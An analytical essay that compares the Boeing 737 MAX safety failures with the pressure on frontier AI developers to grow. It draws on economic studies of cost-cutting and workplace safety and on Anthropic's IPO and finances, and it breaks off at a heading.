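# Does the Boeing lesson apply to frontier AI companies? Pressure to grow compared with pressure to cut costs

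## What the Boeing lesson says, and what it needs to hold at an AI company

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Many commentators trace the crashes to two decades in which Boeing's leaders put shareholder returns ahead of engineering and so weakened the company's engineering checks. This claim, the Boeing lesson, now serves as a general warning about firms whose products can kill. Social Europe's *Will Boeing crash ‘shareholder value’?* draws conclusions from it for corporate governance in general, and Mint's *Boeing seems unable to keep up with its rival Airbus* says it would be ironic if Airbus now adopted the same focus on shareholders.

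People have also applied the lesson to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Google's parent company and Meta have long had public shareholders. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic went public on 19 November. But people who buy shares in an AI company are mostly paying for growth, whereas Boeing's shareholders were collecting cash from a mature business, so it isn't obvious that the same thing goes wrong in both cases.

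### The 737 MAX

Much of what the public knows comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The background starts in 1997, when Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas to be Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant to change Boeing's culture "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm".

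In 2011 Boeing shelved plans for an all-new single-aisle airliner and decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The new engines were larger and sat in a different place, which made the aircraft less stable in some flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them.

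Boeing also wanted pilots of earlier 737s to fly the MAX without training in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and 191 options, so the discount came to between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidance, and found the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about this test. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful MCAS. Hours later the FAA, unaware of the change, let Boeing take MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

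The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight out of Jakarta, until the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later.

Boeing was meanwhile returning large sums to its shareholders. William Lazonick, an economist whose May 2019 article the committee cites, counted $17.4 billion in dividends and $43.1 billion in buybacks between 2013 and 2019. (In a buyback a company purchases its own shares, which hands cash to shareholders and tends to raise the share price.)

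In January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The FAA paused Boeing's plan to expand MAX production and increased inspections (The Nation, 2024).

### From shareholders to the crash

Perell gives the popular short version of the lesson in *Why Did The Boeing 737 Max Crash?* He asks a series of "why" questions that lead from a software failure to lower engineering standards, then to a wish to save money, and finally to the 1997 merger. The full chain, with the evidence that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected, has six links.

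1. Owners demand higher returns. The evidence is Stonecipher's remark, the payouts, and current and former employees who told the committee that financial decisions had displaced engineering ones.
2. Executives turn the demand into targets. Managers of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options after the first flight, to thank him for keeping to the schedule.
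3. Managers set budgets and deadlines to meet the targets. In 2012 Boeing took 2,000 hours out of regression testing of the MAX's avionics (repeat tests that show whether a change has broken something that used to work). It also looked at cutting 3,000 hours from flight-test support and 8,000 from an engineering simulator.
4. Checks weaken. In 2013 management turned down an engineer's request for a synthetic airspeed indicator, a computed speed against which to compare the measured one, because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. After the 2016 redesign Boeing did not redo its failure analyses of MCAS.
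5. A hazard goes undetected. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.
6. An accident follows.

Some people at Boeing detected the hazard in MCAS. In 2015 an employee asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 an engineer asked whether its repeated activation was a safety issue. Colleagues with the power to fix the problem either never heard about it or dismissed it. So the lesson doesn't require a company to be ignorant of its own dangers, and it could still apply to AI developers, whose leaders talk about danger all the time.

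The evidence is much better for the middle of the chain than for the top. Internal emails, slides and interviews document the test hours, the schedule pressure and the wish to avoid simulators. For the step from shareholders to executives, the committee relied on press reports, employees' recollections and Lazonick, who wrote only that the payouts may have contributed to Boeing's spending too little on testing and safety analysis. The buybacks he counted also came too late to have taken money from those tests. Boeing signed the Southwest contract in December 2011 and cut the test hours in 2012, and his count begins in 2013. The buybacks are better evidence of what Boeing's leaders valued than of where the safety money went.

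Not everyone accepts that money was the root cause. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Some critics blamed the pilots and the airlines' maintenance. The committee answered that both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, though it also recorded that a Lion Air mechanic had fitted the faulty sensor the day before the crash, and that the previous crew had not logged how they regained control. A commentary in Fortune (2024) blames an engineering error and, behind it, a failure of culture. It describes the error as a single point of failure in a system that Boeing had wrongly judged not to be safety-critical. Hopkins (2025) attributes the crashes to poor engineering design and the 2024 blow-out to a manufacturing defect, and thinks the current chief executive's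 campaign to change Boeing's culture is misdirected. The committee itself laid much of the blame on the FAA. Most of these accounts are compatible with the chain, since a design error explains how the hazard arose but not why nobody stopped it. It is harder to reconcile the chain with the view of Nell Minow, a corporate-governance specialist who spoke to MacLellan (2024) for *Boeing's board faces scrutiny yet again*. She agrees that Boeing put financial engineering first, but she thinks the board could let that happen because it felt too little pressure, since Boeing had one major competitor and contracts that guaranteed it business.

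### The race with Airbus

Boeing's commercial aircraft division was under heavy competitive pressure in 2011. In December 2010 its rival Airbus had launched the A320neo, a single-aisle airliner with new engines, and promised up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency. James Albaugh, who ran the Boeing division, was at first unimpressed. He told employees in January 2011 that it was hard to find a business case for putting new engines on the 737, and that the right answer was probably a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

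That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years, reportedly called Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, including 130 A320neos, and pledged to buy 200 Boeing 737s, 100 of the existing model and 100 with new engines. By the end of August, after seven months of doubts from Albaugh, Boeing had launched the MAX with commitments for 496 aircraft from five customers.

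So Boeing was short of time as well as keen to save money, and the MAX makes it hard to pull the two apart. The committee cites an analyst who in 2011 put the cost of an all-new aircraft at around $10 billion and the cost of re-engining at about $3 billion. Boeing went on to spend more than four times the larger sum on buybacks. If the estimate was anywhere near right, Boeing could probably have afforded the new aircraft. It could not have delivered one before Airbus had taken a large share of its customers. (An owner content with lower returns might have let American go and built the new aircraft anyway, so shareholders don't drop out of the story altogether.)

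The factory was under similar strain. In 2018 Boeing was raising MAX output, and it rehired retired employees to keep the lines moving. Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the plant in Renton, Washington, told the 737's general manager that the military would halt production over safety problems like the ones he was seeing. By Pierson's account, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. The plant's struggle to build more aircraft each month is a closer parallel to a fast-growing AI company than Boeing's buybacks are.

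The objection that AI developers aren't returning billions to shareholders applies to only half of what happened at Boeing. But the threat that prompted the MAX came from a customer and a competitor, and Boeing would have faced it even if it had been privately held.

### Who has applied the lesson to AI

*What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argues that Boeing shows how easily profit can override safety. The Center says the tension is sharper at AI companies because they are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most intellectual work) and their executives have a personal legacy at stake. It accepts that these executives probably mean what they say about safety, but argues that an approaching launch date tempts them to take shortcuts, and that shortcuts meant for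 one occasion become habits and then culture. As evidence, it quotes an alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems act as people intend) who said on resigning from OpenAI that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Shareholders are missing from this version. The pressure comes from rivals, deadlines and ambition, so the article keeps the lower links of the chain and swaps out the top one. Given how the MAX began, that may well be the right repair. It is still a different claim from the one about Boeing's turn towards shareholder returns, and one departing employee's remark is thin support for it. (The article also calls MCAS an autopilot. MCAS was a flight-control feature, and it acted while the pilots were flying by hand.)

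Anthropic's stock market listing brought shareholder pressure, the first step in the Boeing chain, back into the argument as a forecast. The Irish Times' *Will Anthropic’s $2tn IPO make AI safer or more dangerous?* (2026) raised the possibility that investors' demands would conflict with safety warnings from inside the industry. Critics in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) expect the listing to test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success.

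Other writers have used different precedents. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose paper Fortune (2026) covered in June, chose Ben & Jerry's. The ice-cream maker, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the very few for-profit companies that have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. Nobody at Boeing had that power, and if the guardians at an AI company can use theirs in practice, the chain of events seen at Boeing could stop at its first step. An August article in Fortune (2026) uses aviation to make a point about marketing. It argues that an Anthropic television advertisement about AI's dangers left viewers afraid of every AI company, and that airlines learned long ago what happens when a company uses safety as a selling point.

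### Four premises

The full Boeing lesson, including the part about shareholders, applies to a frontier AI developer only if four things are true. Investors must reward something that safety work gets in the way of. They must be able to make managers deliver it. There must be no outside checker that catches what the company's own checks miss. And safety work must take enough money or time that managers gain by skimping on it.

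By the usual account, Boeing's shareholders wanted profit and cash, which created cost-cutting pressure, meaning pressure from owners to raise profit or cash flow by spending less on a largely fixed volume of business. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that Anthropic ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion, which assumes a great deal of growth that hasn't happened yet. Growth-valuation pressure is the pressure to deliver the capability and revenue that a high valuation already assumes. It gives managers no particular reason to cut a testing budget, but it does give them a reason to finish testing sooner. Investors could in principle reward caution, since a disaster might end the growth, but Boeing's example is not encouraging. Its shares rose from $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash to $440 nine days before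 the Ethiopian one.

Enforcement looks like the weakest part of the comparison if we consider only shareholder votes. Market discipline covers all the ways providers of capital reward or punish managers: the share price, refusal of new money, votes and contract terms. At Boeing, votes came late. MacLellan reports that Vanguard, the largest shareholder, voted in 2020, after both crashes, against the director who had chaired the audit committee. At AI companies, votes may hardly matter. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, argues that shares with extra votes for founders in effect silence public investors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that Anthropic's founders kept 50.1 per cent of the voting power on general shareholder matters. But AI developers are asking their shareholders for more money, while Boeing was giving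 money back to its own. A company that will need another round of funding has to care what investors think, even if they can't outvote its founders.

By law, an airliner also needs a public regulator's approval before anyone may use it. The FAA had that role for the MAX and performed it badly, in part because it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. The Center for AI Policy complained in 2024 that the United States had no AI safety legislation, and Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026), an opinion article from October, argues that no public authority yet has the power to evaluate the risk or stop deployment. If these advocates are right, AI developers lack even a weak outside check, and the lesson applies to them with more force. One part of the lesson would not apply, though. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an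 addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might have meant more certification work and more pilot training. A company with no regulator to satisfy has no reason to relabel a feature in this way, and it has to rely entirely on its internal checks.

Boeing could put figures on the cost of safety: $1 million per Southwest aircraft and 2,000 hours of testing. An AI developer faces two kinds of cost. Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power that go into testing models, making them safe, securing them and monitoring their use. Delay cost is the revenue, market position and valuation that the company loses by releasing a model later. A company with plenty of investors' money can cover the first in full and still be unwilling to accept the second. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke about the second on the day of the listing. In an interview quoted by WPXI,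 he said his company could drive at 200 miles an hour but was choosing something like 90 while it worked out how to do that safely. How long it can hold back depends partly on how many customers it loses to faster competitors.

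## How pressure to cut costs affects safety at mature firms

When owners press a mature company to cut costs, safety spending is one of the easier things to cut. Suppose a hypothetical plant spends $1 million a year on inspections, which lower the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 0.6 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The inspections prevent an average of $2 million in losses a year, so they are a good investment. But a manager who cancels them is certain to add $1 million to this year's profit and has a 97 per cent chance of getting through the next five years without an accident. With the inspections, that chance would have been 99 per cent, so if five years pass without an accident, the owners can learn almost nothing from that about whether the manager cancelled the inspections.

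Companies don't generally track their safety spending, according to Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, and much of it takes the form of lost output rather than purchases. Alcoa, the aluminium maker, limited forklifts to four miles an hour on one production floor to reduce collisions. Many plants forbid anyone to use a faulty machine until it is properly repaired. A manager can therefore save money by letting people hurry, without cancelling any safety purchase. Safety practitioners repeatedly told Cohn and Wardlaw that tight budgets got in the way of their work. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, on a decision not to replace a worn valve. It attributed that decision to pressure to cut costs.

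### Why sensible investors don't prevent it

If cancelling inspections saves $1 million now but loses $2 million later, investors should value the shares lower, and a manager who cares about the share price should keep the inspections. The economist Michael Jensen argued along these lines in 1986. He thought managers sacrificed the long term only when they cared too little about the share price or misunderstood what moved it. Stein (1989) replied in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* with a model in which managers make this sacrifice even though investors are never fooled.

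In Stein's model a company's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a one-off part, which is noise. Investors see only the total, and they use it to forecast future earnings. Managers can raise this year's total by giving up some of next year's, for instance by skipping a worthwhile investment that the accounts would have recorded as an ordinary operating cost. The first dollar they raise this way costs them no more than a normal return, and each further dollar costs more. They stop when

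c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here b is the amount managers add to this year's earnings, and c′(b) is the amount they lose from next year's earnings for the last dollar added. Investors require a return of r, and they give this year's earnings a weight of α when they forecast. Managers give today's share price a weight of π. Suppose r is 10 per cent. Managers who ignore today's share price (π = 0) will give up at most $1.10 next year for an extra dollar now, which is the efficient amount. If π is 0.1 and α is 0.5, they will give up as much as $1.83.

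Investors expect managers to pad earnings somewhat and deduct the padding from reported earnings, so on average they price the shares correctly. But a manager who stopped padding would still suffer the deduction, because investors couldn't tell that anything had changed. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would be better off with no padding and no deduction, but if investors took earnings at face value, managers would have a reason to inflate them.

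Stein's argument depends on outsiders being unable to see what managers sacrifice. He accepts that outsiders can see some investments, such as a new factory, and expects managers to spare those and cut whatever is least visible in the accounts. He doesn't discuss safety, but safety spending that companies themselves don't track fits his description very closely.

He also expected the problem to be milder at start-ups. When a company's value depends on a product it hasn't developed yet, this year's earnings are a poor guide to later ones, so α is small. With α at 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, managers give up $1.34 instead of $1.83. On this reasoning, a frontier AI developer should feel less pressure than Boeing did to cut costs to improve its next earnings report. But π rises when a company has to sell new shares to fund itself, and AI developers keep needing money. Their investors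 may also focus on something other than earnings. Aghion and Stein (2008) analyse how firms choose between growth and profit margins when the stock market's emphasis shifts between them.

### Firms that are short of money

Airlines were an early test, because their accidents are hard to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. She used a Poisson model, a standard way to analyse counts of rare events, to estimate how an airline's accident rate per flight varied with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating expenses) in the previous year. The model also accounted for other things that affect risk, such as the length of flights, the airline's experience and whether it flew in Alaska. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early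 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

The estimate is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level (coefficient −0.969, standard error 0.537). It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, which counts against the explanation that some managers are simply good at both profit and safety. The effect seems to come mostly from the smaller airlines, though. At the six largest, which included American, Delta and United, she found no clear link between profit and accidents, and she suggests that the FAA may have constrained them more tightly or that they could raise money more easily. The accident data alone could not establish that the size groups differ, but her data on incidents (hazards that stopped short of an accident) clearly did for 1981 to 1986. Lower profit went with more reported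 incidents at small and medium-sized airlines and with fewer at the largest. Airlines may differ in how fully they report incidents, but the pattern makes her study weaker evidence against Boeing, which was big and had no trouble raising money.

Cohn and Wardlaw linked the injury logs that employers must keep to the finances of 2,251 listed American firms across industries from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22 per cent of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 per cent higher the following year, relative to the average rate. They warn against treating this as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. An earlier, smaller study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt.

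For better evidence, Cohn and Wardlaw turned to three events that changed some firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. A 2004 tax break let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 hurt firms whose loans happened to fall due then. Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies had for their other businesses, so they could look at injuries in those companies' non-oil workplaces. In all three cases, injuries moved in the opposite direction to cash. The estimates imply that a firm with one standard deviation more cash flow would have 8.4 to 11.9 per cent fewer injuries.

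Two of these three tests have weaknesses. In the credit-crisis test, injury rates at the affected workplaces were already following a different trend from those in the comparison group before the crisis began. The oil test covers only 150 workplaces belonging to 19 firms. Still, it would be something of a coincidence if all three were misleading in the same direction. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that an injury rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6.1 per cent lower market value. They are cautious about cause here too, since badly run firms may have both more injuries and lower values, but Stein's model would predict this pattern if the savings harmed shareholders as well as workers.

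Rose's study and Cohn and Wardlaw's study measured shortage of money, not pressure from owners. An airline with thin margins may have patient shareholders. Boeing was under pressure from its owners but was not short of money. It could spend tens of billions of dollars on buybacks, so it could have afforded the test hours it cut. The two studies are therefore good evidence that safety suffers when money is tight, but only indirect evidence that pressure from owners harms it.

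### Firms with a target to hit

Earnings forecasts come closer to what people mean by investor pressure. Stock analysts publish predictions of a company's earnings, and managers try hard to meet them. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared firms that met or only just beat the forecast with firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. Their sample contains 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces at 868 firms and excludes financial firms and regulated industries, according to an article by the two researchers that the MEC&F Expert Engineers blog reposted, *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

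According to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts to meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*, about one worker in 24 was hurt at firms that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at other firms. After adjustment for other differences, the injury rate was 5 to 15 per cent higher in periods when a firm met or just beat its forecast. Caskey and Ozel link the extra injuries to heavier workloads and to unusually large cuts in discretionary spending, which managers can change at will.

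The most dangerous firms were those whose managers had a target within reach. If weak finances alone had caused the injuries, the firms that missed their targets should have been the most dangerous.

Madsen found something similar at 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, according to a Brigham Young University news release. The airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 per cent that results were above or below an airline's profit goal, an accident became 7 per cent less likely. Madsen doubted that anyone was consciously sacrificing safety to meet the target. His findings seem to conflict with Rose's, which associated higher profits with fewer accidents. But her main model estimated a single slope from low profit to high, so it could not have detected a higher accident risk in the middle.

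Lenders can press harder than shareholders. When a company breaks a condition of its loan, the lender gains a say in how the company is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety for rank-and-file employees then gets worse, and attributes this to cost-cutting imposed by creditors. In this case the pressure clearly comes from the lenders, although a company that breaks its loan conditions is often already in trouble.

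### Demanding owners and falling injuries

A private equity firm buys a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aims to sell it later at a profit. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) compared the workplaces of 244 listed US companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007 with workplaces of similar size in the same industries. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after it, injuries per employee fell by 11.1 to 15.0 per cent relative to the comparison group. If demanding owners were bad for safety as such, these buyouts ought to be among the worst cases. Jonathan Cohn said in Texas McCombs' *Workplace Injuries Decline After Private Equity Buyouts* that he and his co-authors had expected injuries to rise and were surprised by the results.

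The new owners cut jobs mostly in workplaces where few people got hurt, so closing dangerous plants probably doesn't explain the fall in injuries. A change in how injuries were recorded probably doesn't explain it either, because government inspectors who arrived without notice also became less likely to find violations. Injuries fell less at companies that took on more debt in the buyout, which agrees with earlier work by Cohn and Wardlaw, but on average the other changes the new owners made outweighed the effect of the debt.

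It is less certain why injuries fell after buyouts. Executives told the researchers that companies collected more information after a buyout, sometimes including safety figures, and monitored operations more closely, though people who run buyouts have reasons to speak well of them. Jensen would have seen this as support for his view that takeovers and heavy debt discipline lax managers, who may well run dangerous plants. But the visible changes in governance, such as a new board chair or extra directors, had no relation to the fall in injuries, and injuries fell less where the chief executive was replaced.

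The other possible explanation is relief from stock market pressure. Injuries fell more at companies that had shown signs of short-term pressure, such as coverage by many analysts, shareholders who traded often, and accounting adjustments that raised reported earnings. In the abstract of their 2018 draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw linked the fall in injuries to this relief. By 2020 they called any such conclusion speculative, since companies with these features may differ from others in many ways.

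The buyout results contradict the simple claim that demanding owners make companies less safe, because private equity owners are about as demanding as owners get. The results fit better with Stein's account, in which the harm comes from owners who can't see what managers are giving up. A private equity firm can ask for the injury figures and find out why they changed. Gilje and Wittry, in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety at US coal mines was worse under listed owners, and they too point to shareholders knowing less than managers.

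*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports that firms followed by more stock analysts have lower injury rates, and that their managers discuss safety more on earnings calls. Cohn and colleagues, however, treated heavy coverage as a sign of short-term pressure. Both may be right, because analysts publish the forecasts that managers strain to meet and also ask questions that managers would otherwise avoid.

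Close supervision by owners doesn't always help. HealthExec's *When private equity moves in, safety performance falls off* covers a study by Song and colleagues, who found that safety got worse at American hospitals under private equity ownership and blamed this largely on too few staff. Mortality was slightly lower, perhaps because the hospitals had taken in younger patients and transferred more of them elsewhere. One possible explanation is that owners have a stronger financial reason to protect workers than patients. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a workplace injury costs the firm roughly $99,000, part of it in the higher wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs, so an owner who watches costs closely has good reason to prevent injuries. A hospital's owner may bear much less of the cost when a patient catches an infection.

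Having plenty of money doesn't reliably protect safety either. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used swings in world commodity prices to study US metal mines. Higher prices substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules. When metal is worth more, each hour that a mine stops for safety costs its owner more. Changes that only gave the mines extra cash lowered injuries. Boeing's Renton plant was under similar pressure to keep producing in 2018, when orders were waiting and managers were trying to build faster. An AI developer with more customers than it can serve would be too.

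### What injury records can't show

Most of this evidence is about sprains, bruises and cuts. At the workplaces Cohn and Wardlaw studied, about 4 per cent of employees had a recordable injury in a given year, and the leading causes of American workplace injuries are contact with objects, falls and overexertion. Such injuries are common enough for researchers to detect a 10 per cent change, but disasters are not. The airlines Rose studied averaged 0.165 fatal accidents a year each, or about 120 in total across 726 airline-years, and she considered this too few for precise estimates. A researcher testing whether payouts to shareholders lead to fatal design flaws in airliners would have only a handful of manufacturers and very few flaws to study.

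The logs also cover only a company's own workers. The 346 people who died on the two 737 MAX flights would not appear in Boeing's figures, and Boeing's factories could have been safe while it designed MCAS. Rose's data do include passengers, but most airline accidents come from causes that an airline controls, such as crew error, poor maintenance and inadequate training. Product recalls are a closer match, and Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 2014 working paper by Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam with evidence that firms with more debt are more likely to recall a product. But the reason for a recall can be anything from a faulty label to a lethal defect.

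These studies also cover too short a period to detect harm that takes many years to appear. Rose related accidents to the previous year's profit. Cohn and Wardlaw looked back as far as three years, and the buyout study followed companies for four. Boeing cut its avionics test hours in 2012 and the first MAX crashed in 2018, so the cuts would have appeared harmless under all of these methods.

Minor injuries can indicate the risk of disaster if the two have common causes. Rose assumes this about fatal and non-fatal accidents, which is reasonable when both come from tired crews or skipped maintenance. It is much less plausible for MCAS, where the danger lay in the decision to rely on one sensor and the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. Injury studies show that financial pressure can affect safety on the factory floor. At present, the only evidence on whether it affects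 design decisions in the same way comes from case histories, which people choose because something went wrong.

### When cost-cutting is most dangerous

Pressure to cut costs appears to do most harm where owners can't see what managers are cutting and where managers are slightly short of a target or of cash. It also matters whether anyone else can penalize the company for the harm. ISHN's *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations*, a trade article on Caskey and Ozel's study, reports that the link between earnings targets and injuries is weaker at firms with unions or government contracts and where injuries raise the cost of workers' compensation insurance. FAA attention may also explain why safety at the large airlines Rose studied held steady when profits fell.

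Workers notice most of the hazards in these studies because they are the ones who get hurt, and the consequences appear within a year or two. Cost-cutting is likely to be more dangerous when the risk is hidden in a design, the victims are customers or strangers, and the managers who cut the costs will probably have moved on before anyone is harmed. Boeing sold a great deal to the government and needed a regulator's approval, but this did little to protect against a hazard that its own chief project engineer didn't know about.

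## How pressure to grow reaches decisions at AI developers

Boeing's managers could please shareholders by spending less on aircraft that customers had already ordered. Most of the value of a frontier AI developer's shares depends on future sales, so its managers can usually raise the share price more by growing faster than by cutting costs. This incentive is called growth-valuation pressure.

Suppose investors value a company by the profit they expect five years from now:

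V = R × (1 + g)⁵ × m × k ÷ (1 + r)⁵

R is this year's revenue, g is its yearly growth, and m is the profit margin, the share of revenue left as profit. Investors pay k times a year's profit for a company and require a yearly return of r. Two hypothetical companies each have revenue of $10 billion, with a k of 15 and an r of 10 per cent.

| | Mature company | Fast-growing company |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and margin | 3% and 10% | 50% and 30% |
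| Value | $10.8 billion | $212 billion |
| Value with one more point of margin | $11.9 billion (+10%) | $219 billion (+3%) |
| Value with one more point of yearly growth | $11.3 billion (+5%) | $219 billion (+3%) |

A point of margin is worth twice as much as a point of growth at the mature company but the same at the fast-growing one, so the fast-growing company's investors have no reason to ignore margins. Growth has the largest effect on its price because growth can change by so much. If growth drops from 50 to 30 per cent a year, the fast-growing company loses half its value. Its margin would have to fall from 30 per cent to below 15 to cause the same loss. The mature company would lose only 14 per cent of its value if it stopped growing altogether.

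A safety programme that permanently costs 1 per cent of revenue takes 10 per cent off the value of the mature company and 3 per cent off the value of the fast-growing one. The fast-growing company's managers therefore gain less by cancelling it, but they have much more to fear from any precaution that lets a competitor take their customers.

The formula leaves out two things that matter at AI developers. Investors usually also lower k when growth slows, so a slowdown hurts more than the formula implies. Growth also costs money, because a developer has to pay for computing power before it can sell any.

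Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, did a fuller version of this calculation for Anthropic, and Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* sets out his three scenarios. In the middle one, revenue reaches $1 trillion by 2036 with an operating margin of 27.5 per cent, and the company's shares are worth $1.475 trillion today. In the best, revenue reaches $1.5 trillion with a 40 per cent margin, and the shares are worth $4.04 trillion. In the worst, revenue reaches only $200 billion, margins fall towards those of cheap mass-market models, computing stays expensive, and the company doesn't survive. Damodaran changes several inputs at once, so the scenarios don't isolate the effect of growth, but revenue is the input that can vary the most.

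Damodaran also accounts for regulation in his valuation of Anthropic, by lowering the margin. His estimates of what premium and mass-market models will earn imply a margin of 32.5 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), so the 27.5 per cent he used includes a deduction of about five points. In the simple formula, that deduction lowers the value by 15 per cent. A serious slowdown would lower it far more.

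### Anthropic's price and its sales

According to The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026), investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion that May. In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each. That made the company worth about $1.5 trillion, according to The Tech Portal, including shares that employees and others have the right to acquire.

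Anthropic disclosed its accounts in its registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the American public, and in an amendment of 2 November. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Revenue in the first three months of 2026 exceeded the total for 2025.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
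|---|---|---|---|
| First | about $4.7 billion | more than 100% | loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.56 billion | about 145% | profit of $974 million |
| Third | $16.96 billion | 47% | loss of $567 million |

The third-quarter loss is less alarming than it appears. It includes a $2 billion charge for a programme that matches donations, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains, and no cash left the company for it. Without that charge Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It also ran out of computing capacity and had to buy $5 billion worth at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. (Headlines about a net loss of $104 billion in nine months refer mainly to an accounting effect. Anthropic had borrowed money that lenders can convert into shares, and the debt grows on paper whenever the company becomes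 more valuable.)

The slowdown in growth mattered more to investors. In October Anthropic told shareholders at a private gathering that revenue had grown by about 45 per cent in the third quarter, a third of the previous quarter's rate. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of the company by about a quarter, from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, after seeing financial details at an investor event. They had also learned that computing costs were rising, so we can't attribute the whole cut to slower growth.

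The shares recovered quickly, closing at $110.76 on 1 December, according to *Anthropic Aktie vor dem Debüthoch* (2026). By the same share count, that again values the company at about $2 trillion. The forecasts behind such prices assume fast growth. *Die Mega-Bullen sind los* (2026) reports that analysts at Citizens, a bank, expect revenue of $52.5 billion in 2026 and $137 billion in 2027, and that Melius Research expects around $430 billion in 2029. To grow from $52.5 billion to $430 billion, Anthropic would have to double its revenue every year for three years.

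OpenAI is still private, so its figures are unaudited claims, forecasts and press reports, and most of those below are old. Investors valued it at roughly $852 billion in the spring of 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected it to finish 2025 with annualized revenue (one month's sales multiplied by twelve) of $20 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025). The same article puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $1.4 trillion and the operating loss the company forecast for 2028 at $74 billion, about three-quarters of that year's expected revenue. INDmoney's *Anthropic IPO Watch* (2026), a blog post from an investment platform, puts annualized revenue at about $25 billion in February 2026. If these numbers are roughly right, OpenAI has promised its suppliers more than Anthropic has, and it did so when its revenue was much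 lower than Anthropic's is now.

### What investors ask about

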